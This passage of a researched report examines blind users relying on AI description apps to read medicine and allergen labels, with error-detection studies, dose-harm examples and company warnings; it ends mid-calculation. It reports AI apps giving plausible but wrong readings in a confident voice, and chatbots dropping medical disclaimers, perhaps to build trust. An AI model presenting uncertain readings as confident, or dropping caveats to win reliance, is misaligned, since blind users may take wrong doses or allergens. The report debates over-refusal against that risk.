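Arielle Silverman, who led the research, said on the podcast that her working hypothesis is that a wrong image description still sounds coherent and confident, so a blind listener may not notice an error that a sighted user could catch by glancing at the picture. Mistakes in automatic captions, by contrast, are often obvious nonsense, and disabled users rated captions as less accurate than non-disabled users did. This fits the hypothesis, although the survey didn't test it. People who use a tool daily might also rate it more highly because they have learned what it does well.

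Some participants in Adnin and Das's study estimated that ChatGPT's answers were 90% or even 99.999% accurate. Others were more sceptical of AI in general but still tended to trust Be My AI's descriptions, partly because these seemed detailed enough. Detail is poor evidence of accuracy, since a model can invent a pattern on a raincoat as easily as it can describe the real one.

Participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues trusted the app, but not completely. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), an early report on the same project, one participant said she "never fully trusted the app" because human descriptions were nearly always more accurate. She still used it. Doubting an app in general doesn't help a user much with a particular answer, because they still can't tell whether that answer is wrong.

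When an answer is obviously bad, users often blame themselves. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) calls this a "self-blame bias". Its participants attributed errors on minor tasks to their own aim or lighting rather than to the model. Adnin and Das saw this even with a picture their participants hadn't taken. Be My AI described a man holding a white cane in his left hand and a dog's lead in his right, when they were the other way round. One participant wondered whether uploading the picture had flipped it.

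People who blame the photo for an error are often right, since blur and bad framing make models much less accurate. But only six of Garg and colleagues' 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo wasn't good enough. Someone who assumes the photo was the problem will take another and may accept the next answer, even if the model misreads clear print. They also won't learn to expect that kind of error.

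### How many errors people notice

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured how many wrong answers blind people catch. They sent 12 blind and low-vision people a phone with an app trained to recognise 15 grocery products, including regular and diet cola, two flavours of sparkling water, and oregano and dill. At home, each participant picked up a product, photographed it and heard the app's answer. They then said whether the answer was right and how certain they were. When the app had low confidence, it said "Don't know", and the participant took more pictures until it named a product. Everyone went through all 15 products twice.

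The app was right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of its errors.

| App's label | Participant's judgement | Average number of trials | Certain or very certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 21.8 | 90% |
| Wrong | Right (missed error) | 3.7 | 84% |
| Wrong | Wrong (caught error) | 3.2 | 76% |
| Right | Wrong (false alarm) | 0.8 | 40% |

About one in seven of the labels that participants accepted was wrong. They felt almost as sure about the errors they missed as about the labels that were right. They also didn't improve with practice, catching 51% of errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, eight of the 12 participants didn't find it difficult to identify errors.

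Participants caught errors when the product didn't feel like the one the app named. A carton of chicken broth, for example, doesn't feel like a can of diced tomatoes. But two cans of sparkling water feel identical, and one participant realised there had been a mistake only when the app gave both the same flavour. Similarly, the owner of the 100 mg and 200 mg boxes may suspect an error if the app gives "200 mg" for both, but has nothing to compare that answer with if they have photographed only one box.

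This experiment used an older kind of image classifier that gave one label per picture, so the 49% doesn't measure how often people would catch a VLM's mistake in reading a dose. Text provides clues that a bare label doesn't, and several participants said they noticed reading errors because the words stopped making sense, but a VLM's errors tend to make sense. The participants also knew they were looking for errors, and four were legally blind but not totally blind, so some could use their remaining sight. A totally blind person in a hurry would probably be less alert. In interviews before the experiment, one participant said, "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it," and the most common answer about checking an app's output was "never".

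Knowing a subject helps people notice errors, but they tend to ask an app about things they don't know. Dey and colleagues describe a participant who caught a wrong measurement only because he already knew the field. Anders Søgaard told Hildebrandt that the risk of error is greatest in complex situations, when people need help most.

Users discover some errors only through their effects. One of Garg and colleagues' respondents noticed that a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and then called the pharmacy. Another heard the name of a medicine they knew they had never had. Users may never discover an error that has no noticeable effect, and will probably remember that reading as a success.

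### How 26 blind people check answers

Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 25 of them totally blind, in September and October 2023. All used Seeing AI and seven used Be My AI. The participants had four main ways of checking answers, and most of these work less well for a dose than for the things they described.

Some users learned an app's habits by trying it where a mistake would do no harm. One man used Be My AI in a bar he knew well, and it listed brands he was sure the bar didn't sell. Others had learned typical OCR errors, such as "dot corn" for "dot com", and corrected them without thinking. This experience teaches users to recognise garbled text but not plausible mistakes. Seeing AI read "10/01" on a work document as October 1st, which sounded reasonable, but the date was January 10th.

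People also used their other senses. One could tell beans from corn by shaking the can, and another knew from the packaging that a supposed ice pop was corn on the cob. Someone using these checks can tell a bottle of syrup from a box of tablets, but not two strengths of the same medicine in identical boxes.

A third method was to try another app, a scanner or a different mode of the same app. When TapTapSee and Seeing AI described the same room, one mentioned a clock and the other a hat, so the user knew something was wrong but not which app to believe. Even when two apps agree, both may have misread the same bad photograph. One participant had a better test for an office phone number that Be My AI had read out: she called it and reached someone else's line. For a medicine, the closest equivalent is to call the pharmacy and ask what it dispensed.

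Participants chose to ask a sighted person when accuracy mattered most. This is also the only one of the four methods that reliably distinguishes 100 mg from 200 mg, provided the person reads the box carefully. But it takes away the privacy and independence that may have led a blind person to use AI. More than half of Garg and colleagues' respondents said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

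The researchers asked participants not to photograph medical information just to provide examples for the study, so the interviews contain little about medicines. They do suggest that failing to check an answer isn't always carelessness. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) say in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* that comparing tools and finding sighted help are often slow and impractical. A single AI description also doesn't show which details would change if the image were described again. In Chen, Iyer and Pavel's test with 15 blind and low-vision people, participants were 4.9 times as good at identifying unreliable claims when a prototype pointed out where several descriptions differed.

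### Do good scene descriptions create trust in text readings?

In the diary study, 8% of the first descriptions contained something false, compared with 46% of the answers to questions about text. The app gave both in the same voice. Users may come to trust the app because of its descriptions of rooms and dogs, and then trust its reading of a label too.

Dey and colleagues warn that trust from low-stakes use may carry over to important tasks, but they didn't measure whether it does, and no published study appears to have tested this. The most suggestive evidence is that sceptics in Adnin and Das's study trusted Be My AI because its descriptions were detailed. Trust also seems to have risen as descriptions improved. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' earlier study, where descriptions were much less accurate, participants rated their trust at 2.43 on a four-point scale and were frequently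 sceptical. However, the later study used a different scale and a newer app that could also answer questions.

A rough calculation shows how the effect could arise. Suppose someone gets 80 scene descriptions and 20 text readings, with the error rates from the diary study, and notices half the errors in each. The app is wrong about 16 times, but the user notices only eight and remembers it as 92% accurate, although its accuracy on text is 54%. If the same person judged text separately, they would notice about five errors in 20 readings and put its accuracy at 77%. So mixing the tasks raises trust in text readings, but missed errors alone would already make it too high.

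Users clearly don't carry the same trust over to every task. Garg and colleagues' respondents were much less willing to rely on AI for allergens than for food labels, and most people in McDonnall's survey chose between AI and a person according to the task. However, users seem to base these choices more on the stakes than on the app's accuracy, so someone can be more careful with a medicine than with a menu and still overestimate how well the app reads either.

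An experiment could test whether accurate scene descriptions make blind people more likely to accept wrong label readings. Researchers would give one group accurate scene descriptions and another group poor ones, then give both the same label readings, some of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones each group accepted.

### People who keep medicines for a human reader

Some blind people don't use AI for medicines, or use it only with a second opinion. A participant in AFB's survey asked AI for the directions on a tube of skin medicine and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". After this obvious error, the participant stopped using AI for such tasks and wrote that they "will always confirm with a human".

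This caution is common in interviews. Dey and colleagues' participants preferred to rely on a person for medical and financial information, even if it meant asking for help. Those in Adnin and Das's study agreed that it wasn't safe to rely completely on AI when deciding which medicines to take. After getting wrong answers, some of Garg and colleagues' respondents turned to people or to ScripTalk's talking labels.

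People sounded more cautious in the interviews than in the survey, in which 39 of 86 people relied mainly on AI to read medication labels. People may describe their habits to a researcher as more careful than they are. The questions also differed, and someone can think it unsafe to rely on AI completely but still use it for most labels.

Saving human help for important questions also requires knowing in advance which questions are important, as Dey and colleagues point out. Asking what is in a cold remedy may seem trivial, but it becomes a question about dosage if the remedy contains paracetamol and the person asking has already taken some for a headache.

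### Overreliance or a reasonable choice

Much of this behaviour looks like overreliance. People in Hong and Kacorri's experiment missed half the errors and felt certain that most of those answers were correct. Many users rarely check the answers, and they blame their photographs for errors the model may have made. If they think an app misreads one label in 50 when it misreads one in 10, they will take risks they wouldn't knowingly accept.

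Using the app can still be the best choice. Suppose the owner of the two boxes needs a tablet late at night and can't reach anyone. An app that is right 80% of the time would cut the risk of error from 50% with a guess to 20%, so using it makes sense even for someone who knows its accuracy. It would make less sense if the dose could wait until the pharmacy opened. A blind person may also reasonably accept some risk of error to keep a diagnosis from a neighbour. Alharbi and colleagues question whether blind people should have to do all this checking when sighted people can use the same technology without it.

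The disagreement is partly about what other help the person had, and partly about whether they knew how often the app was wrong. Surveys have barely measured what other help people had. The evidence on whether they knew how often the app was wrong suggests that they trusted it too much, but that evidence is about groceries, not doses. Even a careful user has no published error rate for doses to consult.

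A blind person may be right to use the app and still trust its answer too much. The people who changed their habits after a bad error turned to a human reader or a talking label, so at least some of them had another option but, before the error, no reason to think they needed it.

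## How a misread dose or allergen does harm

A blind person who takes the wrong dose because an AI misread the label may come to no harm. Many medicines have a wide gap between the dose that works and the dose that injures, so one extra tablet may cause nothing worse than an upset stomach. Others, such as insulin and the anti-clotting drug warfarin, leave little room for error (Grindrod, Gates and colleagues, *ClereMed*, 2014).

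The harm also depends on how often the person repeats the error. Someone who has a new label read out once and then relies on memory may repeat a misreading at every dose, which means 60 wrong doses for a medicine taken twice a day for 30 days.

### From a wrong word to an injury

Someone who takes the wrong drug usually misses the right one as well. Mixing up an antacid and a vitamin hardly matters, but mixing up two types of insulin can be an emergency. Many people with diabetes inject a large dose of long-acting insulin once a day and smaller doses of a fast-acting kind at meals. If they inject the large dose from the fast-acting pen, their blood sugar can soon fall low enough (hypoglycaemia) to cause confusion, a seizure or a coma.

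In the American Foundation for the Blind's 2008 *Access to Drug Labels Survey Report*, a man with low vision said he couldn't tell his insulin bottles apart, injected the wrong one and ended up in hospital. About 100 people chose to answer the online questionnaire about unreadable labels. Their stories predate today's AI reading aids and show how injuries happen, but not how often.

Pharmacies can also dispense the wrong medicine. The Patient Safety Commissioner's *The Safety Gap* (2025), a British report on medicines and sensory impairment, includes focus groups with 11 people with sight loss. One woman had received a medicine whose name sounded like that of her own. She found out only when a stranger remarked on how bright the box was. An app that read the name correctly would have alerted her to the mistake, but if it had substituted the name she expected, it would have falsely reassured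 her.

Misreading a tablet's strength often does little harm. An adult who takes a 400 mg ibuprofen tablet thinking it is 200 mg has still taken an ordinary dose. Misreading warfarin is more dangerous. Patients may have to make up their dose from tablets of several strengths. If a patient needs 5 mg and hears that the 5 mg tablets are 1 mg each, they will take five tablets, a total of 25 mg. After a few days at that dose they could bleed internally, perhaps with no earlier warning signs.

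Using the wrong size of syringe can be as dangerous as taking the wrong strength of drug. Another man in the 2008 survey was prescribed 50-unit insulin syringes, but the pharmacy supplied 100-unit ones. He couldn't read the label, took the wrong dose and passed out from hypoglycaemia.

Taking a daily vitamin twice a day is usually harmless. The worst frequency errors involve medicines taken once a week, such as methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. If someone takes the weekly dose every day, the drug can stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells, and people have died from this mistake. An app could cause it by getting one word wrong and reading "once weekly" as "once daily". The wrong version may sound more natural, since most tablets are for daily use.

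Small bottles of drops feel much alike, so a blind person may put ear drops in an eye by mistake. Olive oil drops would probably only blur their sight for a while, but acidic drops can burn the eye. Naik, Cacodcar and Dhupdale (2018), in *Challenges faced by the visually disabled in use of medication*, interviewed 146 people in Goa, India, and recorded eight serious medication errors. One caused chemical conjunctivitis, which is eye inflammation from an irritant, and another irritated the person's face. The paper doesn't name the products, so a mix-up of drops is only one possible explanation.

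Missing a warning against combining medicines can do much more harm than missing a drowsiness warning just before bed. Most adults can safely take up to 4 g of paracetamol a day, which is two 500 mg tablets four times a day. If they also take a cold remedy containing the same daily amount, they take 8 g, which can destroy the liver, often with few symptoms on the first day. Habibullah and colleagues cite a study of non-prescription paracetamol in which people with low vision were significantly more likely to make dosing errors, and also more likely to misunderstand warnings about taking several medicines.

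Warnings tend to be in the smallest print on a label. Grindrod and colleagues cite average sizes on pharmacy labels of 6.5 points for warnings, 9.3 for the directions and 13.6 for the pharmacy's logo. A photograph can therefore show the dose legibly while the warning is too blurred to read.

Most tablets lose strength slowly, so taking one shortly after its expiry date rarely matters. It matters more when the patient depends on the full effect. A woman with multiple sclerosis told the American Foundation for the Blind that she had kept using prefilled syringes after they expired. She had a relapse, spent three weeks in hospital and two in rehabilitation, and needed another three months before she could return to work. She blamed the expired medicine, which is plausible, but relapses also happen with medicine that is in date.

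Expiry dates are especially hard for blind people to find. In a Saudi survey that Kentab and colleagues cite, 92% of blind patients had trouble identifying them. Some manufacturers press the date into the package without ink, and people in the Patient Safety Commissioner's focus groups couldn't read those dates. Cameras may also capture these dates poorly, because the digits are the same colour as the background.

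Allergens can be dangerous even at an ordinary dose or in trace amounts. A normal capsule of amoxicillin can cause anaphylaxis in someone with a penicillin allergy. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, but a patient who doesn't know that has to rely on the warning. A trace of peanut can also cause anaphylaxis in a highly sensitive person. Other people with allergies get only a rash or an itchy mouth, but their next reaction may be more severe.

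A misread food label can also lead to the wrong dose of a medicine. People with type 1 diabetes match their insulin to the carbohydrate in a meal. The Patient Safety Commissioner's report lists inaccessible nutrition information among the barriers they face. If someone needs one unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate and an app reads 18 g as 48 g, they will inject three units too many, which could be enough to cause hypoglycaemia.

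### Why an omitted allergen is hard to notice

AI told one participant in AFB's survey to chew tablets from a tube of skin medicine. The participant knew at once that the answer was wrong, because the tube contained no tablets.

Suppose a blind person with a hazelnut allergy asks an app what is in a chocolate bar. The app lists sugar, cocoa butter, milk powder and wheat flour, but leaves out the hazelnuts. The listed ingredients are all in the bar, and nothing about the feel of the wrapper suggests a mistake. The person could notice the omission only if they already knew the bar contained hazelnuts.

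"Does it contain hazelnuts?" is a better question than a general one about the label, because it makes the app address the allergen directly. But a wrong "no" is as hard for the user to catch as an omission. If the app wrongly answers "yes", the user only misses a snack they could have eaten safely.

An app that sometimes misses an allergen can still be very accurate overall. For example, an app might check 1,000 products, 100 of which contain hazelnuts, and miss the hazelnuts in five but never report any that aren't there. It would be right about 99.5% of the products, and only one in 181 of its "no hazelnuts" answers would be wrong. But the important figure for a user allergic to hazelnuts is the 5% of hazelnut products it missed.

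Users can also fail to notice an omission because it does them no harm. Many packets with a "may contain" warning have no trace of the allergen in them. If the app leaves out the warning, someone with the allergy may eat from several of these packets safely and conclude that the app reads ingredient lists well.

### How many users say an error has hurt them

In AFB's 2025 survey, 61 blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions (21%) said that an error had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that the rates differ because blind users can't check the description by looking and because some use AI for riskier tasks, such as reading medical or financial information.

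More frequent use probably also explains part of it. About half of the blind and low-vision users got AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. Someone who hears hundreds of descriptions a year has more chances to be hurt than someone who hears ten, even if each description is equally safe.

The 21% covers all AI descriptions, including those of photos, scenes and documents, and the survey has no separate figure for medicines. The harm also didn't have to be physical. Hanuschock and Silverman quote two cases, one involving the skin medicine and the other a set of tax forms. The AI's information about the forms would have caused serious filing mistakes if the user hadn't checked it with a person. Both users caught the error in time, so the 61 reports include near misses. But the 21% leaves out anyone harmed by an error they never discovered.

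### Why injuries would go unrecorded

No confirmed case has come to light of a blind person being injured because an AI app misread a medicine or food label. The *Blind people* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists one incident, dated April 2024, in which software meant to make websites accessible gave blind visitors inaccurate descriptions. A general web search also turned up no confirmed injury from a misread label. These searches were narrow, and medicines regulators, poison centres or medical journals could have recorded cases.

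Even a thorough search for reports of these errors might find few. In the United Kingdom, patients, carers and health professionals can report suspected problems with medicines through the Yellow Card scheme. For the Patient Safety Commissioner's report, the medicines regulator searched for reports from patients with a history of a vision disorder and found 169. Only four came from people with existing sight loss and concerned the readability of packaging or the quality of the product. More than two million people in the country live with sight loss, so they must make far more than four errors with labels.

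Reporting is voluntary and depends on someone suspecting the cause. A patient who feels faint after a double dose may blame their illness. If they go to hospital, staff may record hypoglycaemia or a dosing error without asking how the patient read the label. Staff may not know that the patient is blind. People in the focus groups said they had not formally disclosed their blindness because they expected staff to understand what a guide dog or a long cane meant.

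The evidence is also split between organisations. The app's company may have the photograph and the wrong answer, but it doesn't know whether the user took the tablet, and the hospital that treats the injury doesn't know about the app's answer. Neither has a reason to report an AI error unless the patient connects the injury to that answer. Even a patient who does may not think to complain about an app to a scheme for medicines.

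### Medication errors without AI

Blind people made mistakes with medicines long before apps could read labels to them. Giles, Panagioti and colleagues (2021) say in *Visual impairment and medication safety* that visually impaired people are known to have a higher risk of medication errors than others, though their paper is a plan for a review and contains no new data. The available surveys mostly asked people whether they had ever made a particular error. Poka, Chanyandura and Witika (2022) asked patients this at an eye clinic in South Africa for *Challenges faced by blind patients using chronic medication at a tertiary hospital*.

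| Survey | People | Took a wrong medicine | Took a wrong dose | Missed a dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naik and colleagues, India | 146 | 7.5% | 10.3% | 30.1% |
| Poka and colleagues, South Africa | 82 | 16% | 33% | 64% |

The South African figures are higher, probably in part because everyone in that survey took medicine for a long-term condition. The Goa group was younger, and only 42 of the 146 people in it took such medicine. Only eight of those 42 could identify their medicines and knew how to take them.

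Results from other surveys vary even more. In Alkhoshaiban and colleagues' Saudi survey, 19% had taken a wrong medicine. In another Indian study, cited by Naik and colleagues, 44% had taken a wrong medicine and every participant had taken a wrong dose. Differences this large suggest the researchers asked different questions or counted errors differently.

The eight serious errors in Goa are the best available indication of the harm that can follow such mistakes. Three involved hypoglycaemia. Besides the eye and face injuries, there was one case each of seizure, high blood pressure and jaundice. If each happened to a different person, 5.5% of the group were seriously harmed. But the errors were self-reported, and without a sighted comparison group the study can't show how many were due to poor sight.

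Participants in South Africa said that mistakes were common early in a treatment and less common once each medicine had its own place. Mistakes happened again when the doctor added a new drug or when participants were in a hurry. More than two-thirds had no particular method for avoiding errors. Some of these people might well be safer with an imperfect app, particularly when a medicine is new and they can't rely on memory to identify it.

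A man in the British focus groups feared that the pharmacy had made a mistake because his new box of insulin felt different from the old one. He read the print with an app, checked with another person, and found that only the packaging had changed. An app that reads labels wouldn't help a woman in the same study, who has to inject 27 units of insulin on each side of her stomach but can't see the numbers on the pen. She loses her place when she counts the clicks, so she now turns the dial roughly as far as she thinks is right.

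No published study appears to have compared how many medication errors blind people make with and without an AI reading aid, so it is unknown whether these aids have caused more injuries than they have prevented.

### A rough calculation of the risk

The number of injuries a user can expect in a year is a product of five factors:

injuries = readings × error rate × share unnoticed × share acted on × share that injures

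Each share applies to what is left after the previous step. For example, the "share acted on" is the share of unnoticed errors that lead someone to take a medicine or eat a food. All the values below are invented.

| Factor | Invented value | Left after this step | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label readings a year | 200 | 200 readings | How often people use AI descriptions, but not how many labels they read |
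| Error rate | 2% | 4 errors | Rates for mixed text and for product names, not for doses |
| Share unnoticed | 50% | 2 errors | About half, for groceries |
| Share acted on | 50% | 1 error | Nothing |
| Share that injures | 1% | 0.01 injuries | Nothing |

With these values, the user acts on one wrong reading a year and is injured once in 100 years. Among 100,000 such users, that would mean 1,000 injuries a year, though the risk may seem acceptable to any one of them.

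None of the five factors has been measured for blind people reading medicine labels with a current app, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the error rate is between 0.5% and 10%, and the shares of errors that go unnoticed and are then acted on are each between 25% and 75%, the user would act on a wrong reading somewhere between once in 16 years and 11 times a year. The range for injuries would be even wider, because the share of these mistakes that injure is probably tiny for someone who takes only vitamins and much larger for someone on insulin or warfarin.

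The surveys are a weak check on the invented values. In the Goa group, 7.5% reported ever taking a wrong medicine, which is fewer than one might expect if blind people acted on a wrong reading every year. But the 200 readings would include food and harmless details such as lot numbers, and people can't report errors they never noticed.

Averages can also obscure the most dangerous errors. Suppose two of the four errors are absurd instructions and the other two are omitted allergens. A user who notices only the absurd instructions has caught half the errors, as in the table, but both remaining errors are dangerous. The share of uncaught errors that cause injury would then be well above the average for all misreadings.

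The first factor would be the easiest to measure, because companies whose apps send photographs to their servers could count how many show a medicine label without knowing who sent them.

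## What the warnings say and whether they work

Some makers of AI reading aids try to prevent these injuries by telling users not to read medicine labels or check for allergens with the app. Be My Eyes has done so from the start, telling testers and future users not to rely on its app to read prescriptions, check ingredient lists for allergens or cross the street. OpenAI recorded this warning in its 2023 system card (a published account of a model's risks) for GPT-4V, the model behind the first Be My AI.

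### Where Be My Eyes' users meet the warnings

In Truthdig's *How the Blind Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a blind writer recalls having to accept two warnings, one about navigation and one about health, before first using Be My AI. The app's maker also warns about medicines on its help page and in its terms, but not in its App Store listing.

| Where the user meets it | Medicines | Allergens |
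|---|---|---|
| First use, as the Truthdig writer recalls it | Don't use it to work out "which prescription bottle is which" | Not mentioned |
| Help page | Don't scan medicines or read dosages | Only "other safety issues" |
| Terms of September 2023 | Don't rely on it for a prescription dosage | Not mentioned in the section on AI |
| Terms of February 2026 | Don't use it to identify a medicine or its dose | Don't rely on it to check for ingredients you are allergic to |
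| App Store listing | No warning | No warning |

The first-use warning is hard to miss, but users may see it months before they pick up a new medicine. Be My Eyes says plainly on its help page that it is not safe to rely on the app for medicine bottles, but only someone who already has doubts is likely to look there.

Few people read terms of service. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 people to join an invented social network. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on its terms, and 98% missed a clause that gave away their first-born child. Be My Eyes' current terms run to more than 6,000 words, which would take over half an hour to listen to at 180 words a minute, but the medicine warning appears near the beginning, in a short list of safety guidelines.

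Be My Eyes has made its terms stricter. In its *Terms of Service* (2023), users agreed not to rely on AI for medical issues such as a prescription dosage. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) added allergens and the identification of medicines to the prohibited uses. The company evidently expects some users to ignore the ban, since the 2026 terms advise people who "ignore these prohibitions" to have a human review the result before deciding what to do.

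Someone who follows that advice by calling a volunteer may break two other rules in the same terms. Users agree not to share health information through the service, except with a trusted member of their own Be My Eyes group or a company in the app's customer support programme. They also agree not to use the service for any critical purpose that could affect their health, and this rule has no such exceptions. Anyone who breaks a rule immediately loses the right to use the app. Taken literally, the terms mean that users can get this help only from people outside the app, such as a relative or pharmacist. The company probably doesn't intend that, because its help page tells users to ask a volunteer if they have questions about an AI answer.

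The terms are also inconsistent about what they forbid. The safety guidelines forbid any use of Be My AI to identify a medicine, while the section on AI forbids only relying on it. Someone who asks the app which box is probably the 100 mg one and then calls the pharmacy to confirm would break the first rule but not the second.

The App Store listing for Be My Eyes offers help with "reading product labels" and with expiry dates. This covers help from volunteers as well as AI, so it doesn't strictly contradict the terms. But product labels include medicine labels, and nothing in the listing would lead a new user to treat a packet of painkillers differently from a tin of soup.

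### What other companies tell users

Microsoft's warning for Seeing AI is broader and doesn't mention labels. The *Seeing AI User Manual* (2024) warns that the app "is not always accurate" and that people shouldn't use it where they could be harmed. It also tells blind people not to make the app their main or only way of learning about their surroundings. Users must assess for themselves whether a particular use could cause unreasonable harm. They would need an error rate to do that for a medicine label, but the manual's entry on performance contains no accuracy figures.

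Two years earlier, Microsoft (2022) had promoted Seeing AI for health products. With Haleon, which makes Centrum vitamins and Sensodyne toothpaste, it added spoken label information for more than 1,500 products sold in the United States and Britain. This feature is easier to defend than a VLM's reading of a photograph because the user scans a barcode, but users have to know which of the two they are hearing.

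Envision promotes health uses more directly. A help page for its assistant, ally, suggests using it to read the screens of blood pressure monitors, glucose meters and thermometers, so that people can buy any brand instead of a talking one. The page has no warning, although a misread glucose level can lead to a wrong insulin dose, just as a misread label can. The App Store listing for Envision's *Ally* offers to translate labels and says the assistant learns a user's dietary needs, also without a safety warning. The listing's "Terms of Use" link leads to a privacy policy. An older *Privacy Policy* (2021) on Envision's own site deals only with data. The app itself may show warnings that these documents omit.

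Google advertises a Food labels mode in Lookout for identifying packaged foods, which is an easier task than ruling out an allergen. Google's *Use image descriptions in TalkBack*, which covers the Android screen reader rather than Lookout, warns only that generative AI is experimental and "some results may be inaccurate". In 2022, the American Foundation for the Blind recommended Lookout's text mode for reading short text, including on a medicine bottle. That mode used OCR, so the recommendation doesn't apply to the VLM Google added later.

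Aira has a free image chat, Access AI, in addition to its interpreters. In its App Store listing, Aira lists labels among the popular uses and offers to have an interpreter check the AI's description. Aira's *Our Terms of Service* (2021), which may have changed since, contains a long warning about crossing streets. The company also disclaims liability for inaccurate information and injury, and says that the "agent" describing the scene may be a person or a bot.

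Meta's page for blind customers, *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision*, promotes text reading without any caution about accuracy. Meta's terms do warn users not to rely on the AI, according to UploadVR. The Blinded Veterans Association's *Meta Glasses Training Guide for Blind and Low Vision Users* (2025) advises users to respond to wrong answers by trying again or asking a more specific question. It promises that a specific question about a banknote will get "the correct answer". Trying again is reasonable for a menu but risky for a medicine, because a user who keeps asking until the answer sounds right may accept the strength they expected even if the label gives a different one.

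General chatbots usually come with a different kind of disclaimer. TechRadar's *Microsoft alters terms of service* reported that in 2024 Microsoft told users its AI services were not substitutes for professional advice. That disclaimer covers questions such as whether to take two painkillers together. Someone asking what is printed on a box isn't asking for advice, and may reasonably think it doesn't apply.

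### Whether warnings change what people do

No published trial appears to have tested whether a warning changes what blind people do after an AI app reads them a medicine label. The nearest evidence is Garg and colleagues' survey, in which 39 of 86 respondents relied mainly on AI for such labels, although several of the tools warn against it. The warnings haven't ended the practice, but they may have deterred some people. There is no way to tell how many without a comparison group who used the same tools without warnings. Some of the 39 may also have used tools that had no such warning.

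Research on other warnings suggests that repetition weakens them. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a warning appeared. Doctors also learn to dismiss warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of studies of prescribing software, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Neither result comes from blind people or spoken warnings. However, someone who hears "AI can make mistakes" after every description of an everyday object has the same reason to ignore the warning, because it is usually irrelevant.

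A warning attached to every answer has another weakness, which doesn't depend on attention. Suppose 5% of an app's readings are wrong. If the same warning follows all of them, then

P(wrong | warning) = P(wrong) = 5%

and the user has learned nothing about the reading they have just heard. The warning may lower their trust in general, which would do some good if they trust the app too much. But it can't help them pick out the wrong answers, as a signal of uncertainty that varied with the photograph might.

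Users who accept that the app makes mistakes still have to decide when to check its answers. The writer M. Leona Godin told Truthdig that she uses Be My AI every day to read things like cooking instructions and the ingredients of a facial cleanser. She said it sometimes gets things wrong but gives her enough information to know whether to ask a sighted person. This works when an answer sounds odd or incomplete, but it would not lead anyone to check a plausible error, such as "200 mg" for a box that says 100 mg. It is also hard to separate low-risk uses from high-risk ones, since even a facial cleanser can contain an allergen.

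Chatbots have largely stopped giving medical disclaimers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, and asked them to interpret 1,500 medical images such as mammograms and chest X-rays. Disclaimers appeared in about 26% of the 2022 models' answers to the health questions, but in only about 1% of the 2025 models' answers. For images, the share fell from about 20% in 2023 to about 1%. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* points out that the researchers counted only statements that the model wasn't qualified to give medical guidance. Advice to see a doctor didn't count, so the models may still have been recommending one.

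None of the images were medicine labels, and the study didn't measure how people reacted. It does suggest that a blind person who uses a general chatbot instead of Be My AI is unlikely to hear a built-in medical warning. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study, says that dropping disclaimers may be a way to win trust and increase use.

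Search engines have a similar problem with placement. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* (Gregory, the Guardian) reported that Google's AI summaries showed no disclaimer when users first saw medical advice. A sighted reader might still notice one further down the screen, but a listener may stop after the answer and never hear it.

### What a spoken warning costs

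A sighted person can skip a printed warning in a fraction of a second, but a blind person has to listen to a spoken one or interrupt it. For example, an app might add: "This reading may be wrong. Check the strength and directions with another person before you take this medicine." At 180 words a minute, this 18-word warning takes six seconds. The answer "This is the 100 mg box" takes two seconds, so the warning would take up three-quarters of the listening time.

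Someone who asked 20 questions a day would spend two minutes a day hearing the warning, or about 12 hours a year. If the app gave the warning only for medicines, someone who read one medicine label a day would spend about 37 minutes a year hearing it. This makes a medicine-only warning much easier to justify, but the app has to recognise that the object is a medicine, and a blurred photo of a plain white bottle may not show that.

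Faster speech helps a little. The Blinded Veterans Association's guide says the speech on Meta's glasses can be set from 0.75 to 1.75 times normal speed. The six seconds would become eight at the slowest setting and 3.4 at the fastest. Meta also tunes the glasses to answer briefly so that speech doesn't interrupt the wearer's hearing for long, according to UploadVR. People who navigate partly by ear have a safety reason to want short answers.

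A warning at the start of an answer delays the information the user asked for, but users may never hear one at the end, because they can tell Meta's glasses to stop as soon as they have heard the strength. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that Be My AI produced 160 words in a typical diary interaction, so a warning at the end would come after almost a minute of speech. Be My Eyes also delivers each answer to screen readers in one piece, so extra words make the user wait longer before hearing anything.

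### Should an app refuse to read medicine labels?

A ban in an app's terms still leaves the decision to the user, but an app that recognises medicines and refuses to read them does not. The case for refusing is that the user can't see the print, may not notice a wrong number and could be badly hurt. No company has published an error rate for doses, and Be My Eyes tells users that its services "have not been tested or approved" for critical, high-risk uses. If a company doesn't know how often its app gets doses wrong, refusing to read them seems the honest thing to do.

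One objection to AI refusing to read medicine labels is that a refusal leaves the label inaccessible. Marc Powell, a blind man whom Microsoft interviewed about shopping for medicines, usually has to ask a shop employee to find the product and read out the package, which can feel intrusive. At home he asks his partner, who can't see well enough to read some of the print. Otherwise he searches the internet or waits for a family member to visit.

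Whether a refusal makes people safer depends on what they do instead. Suppose a share s of users find someone to read the label, with an error rate of 1%. The rest go by memory or touch and are wrong 15% of the time. The app's own error rate is 5%. All these figures are invented. Refusing reduces errors only if

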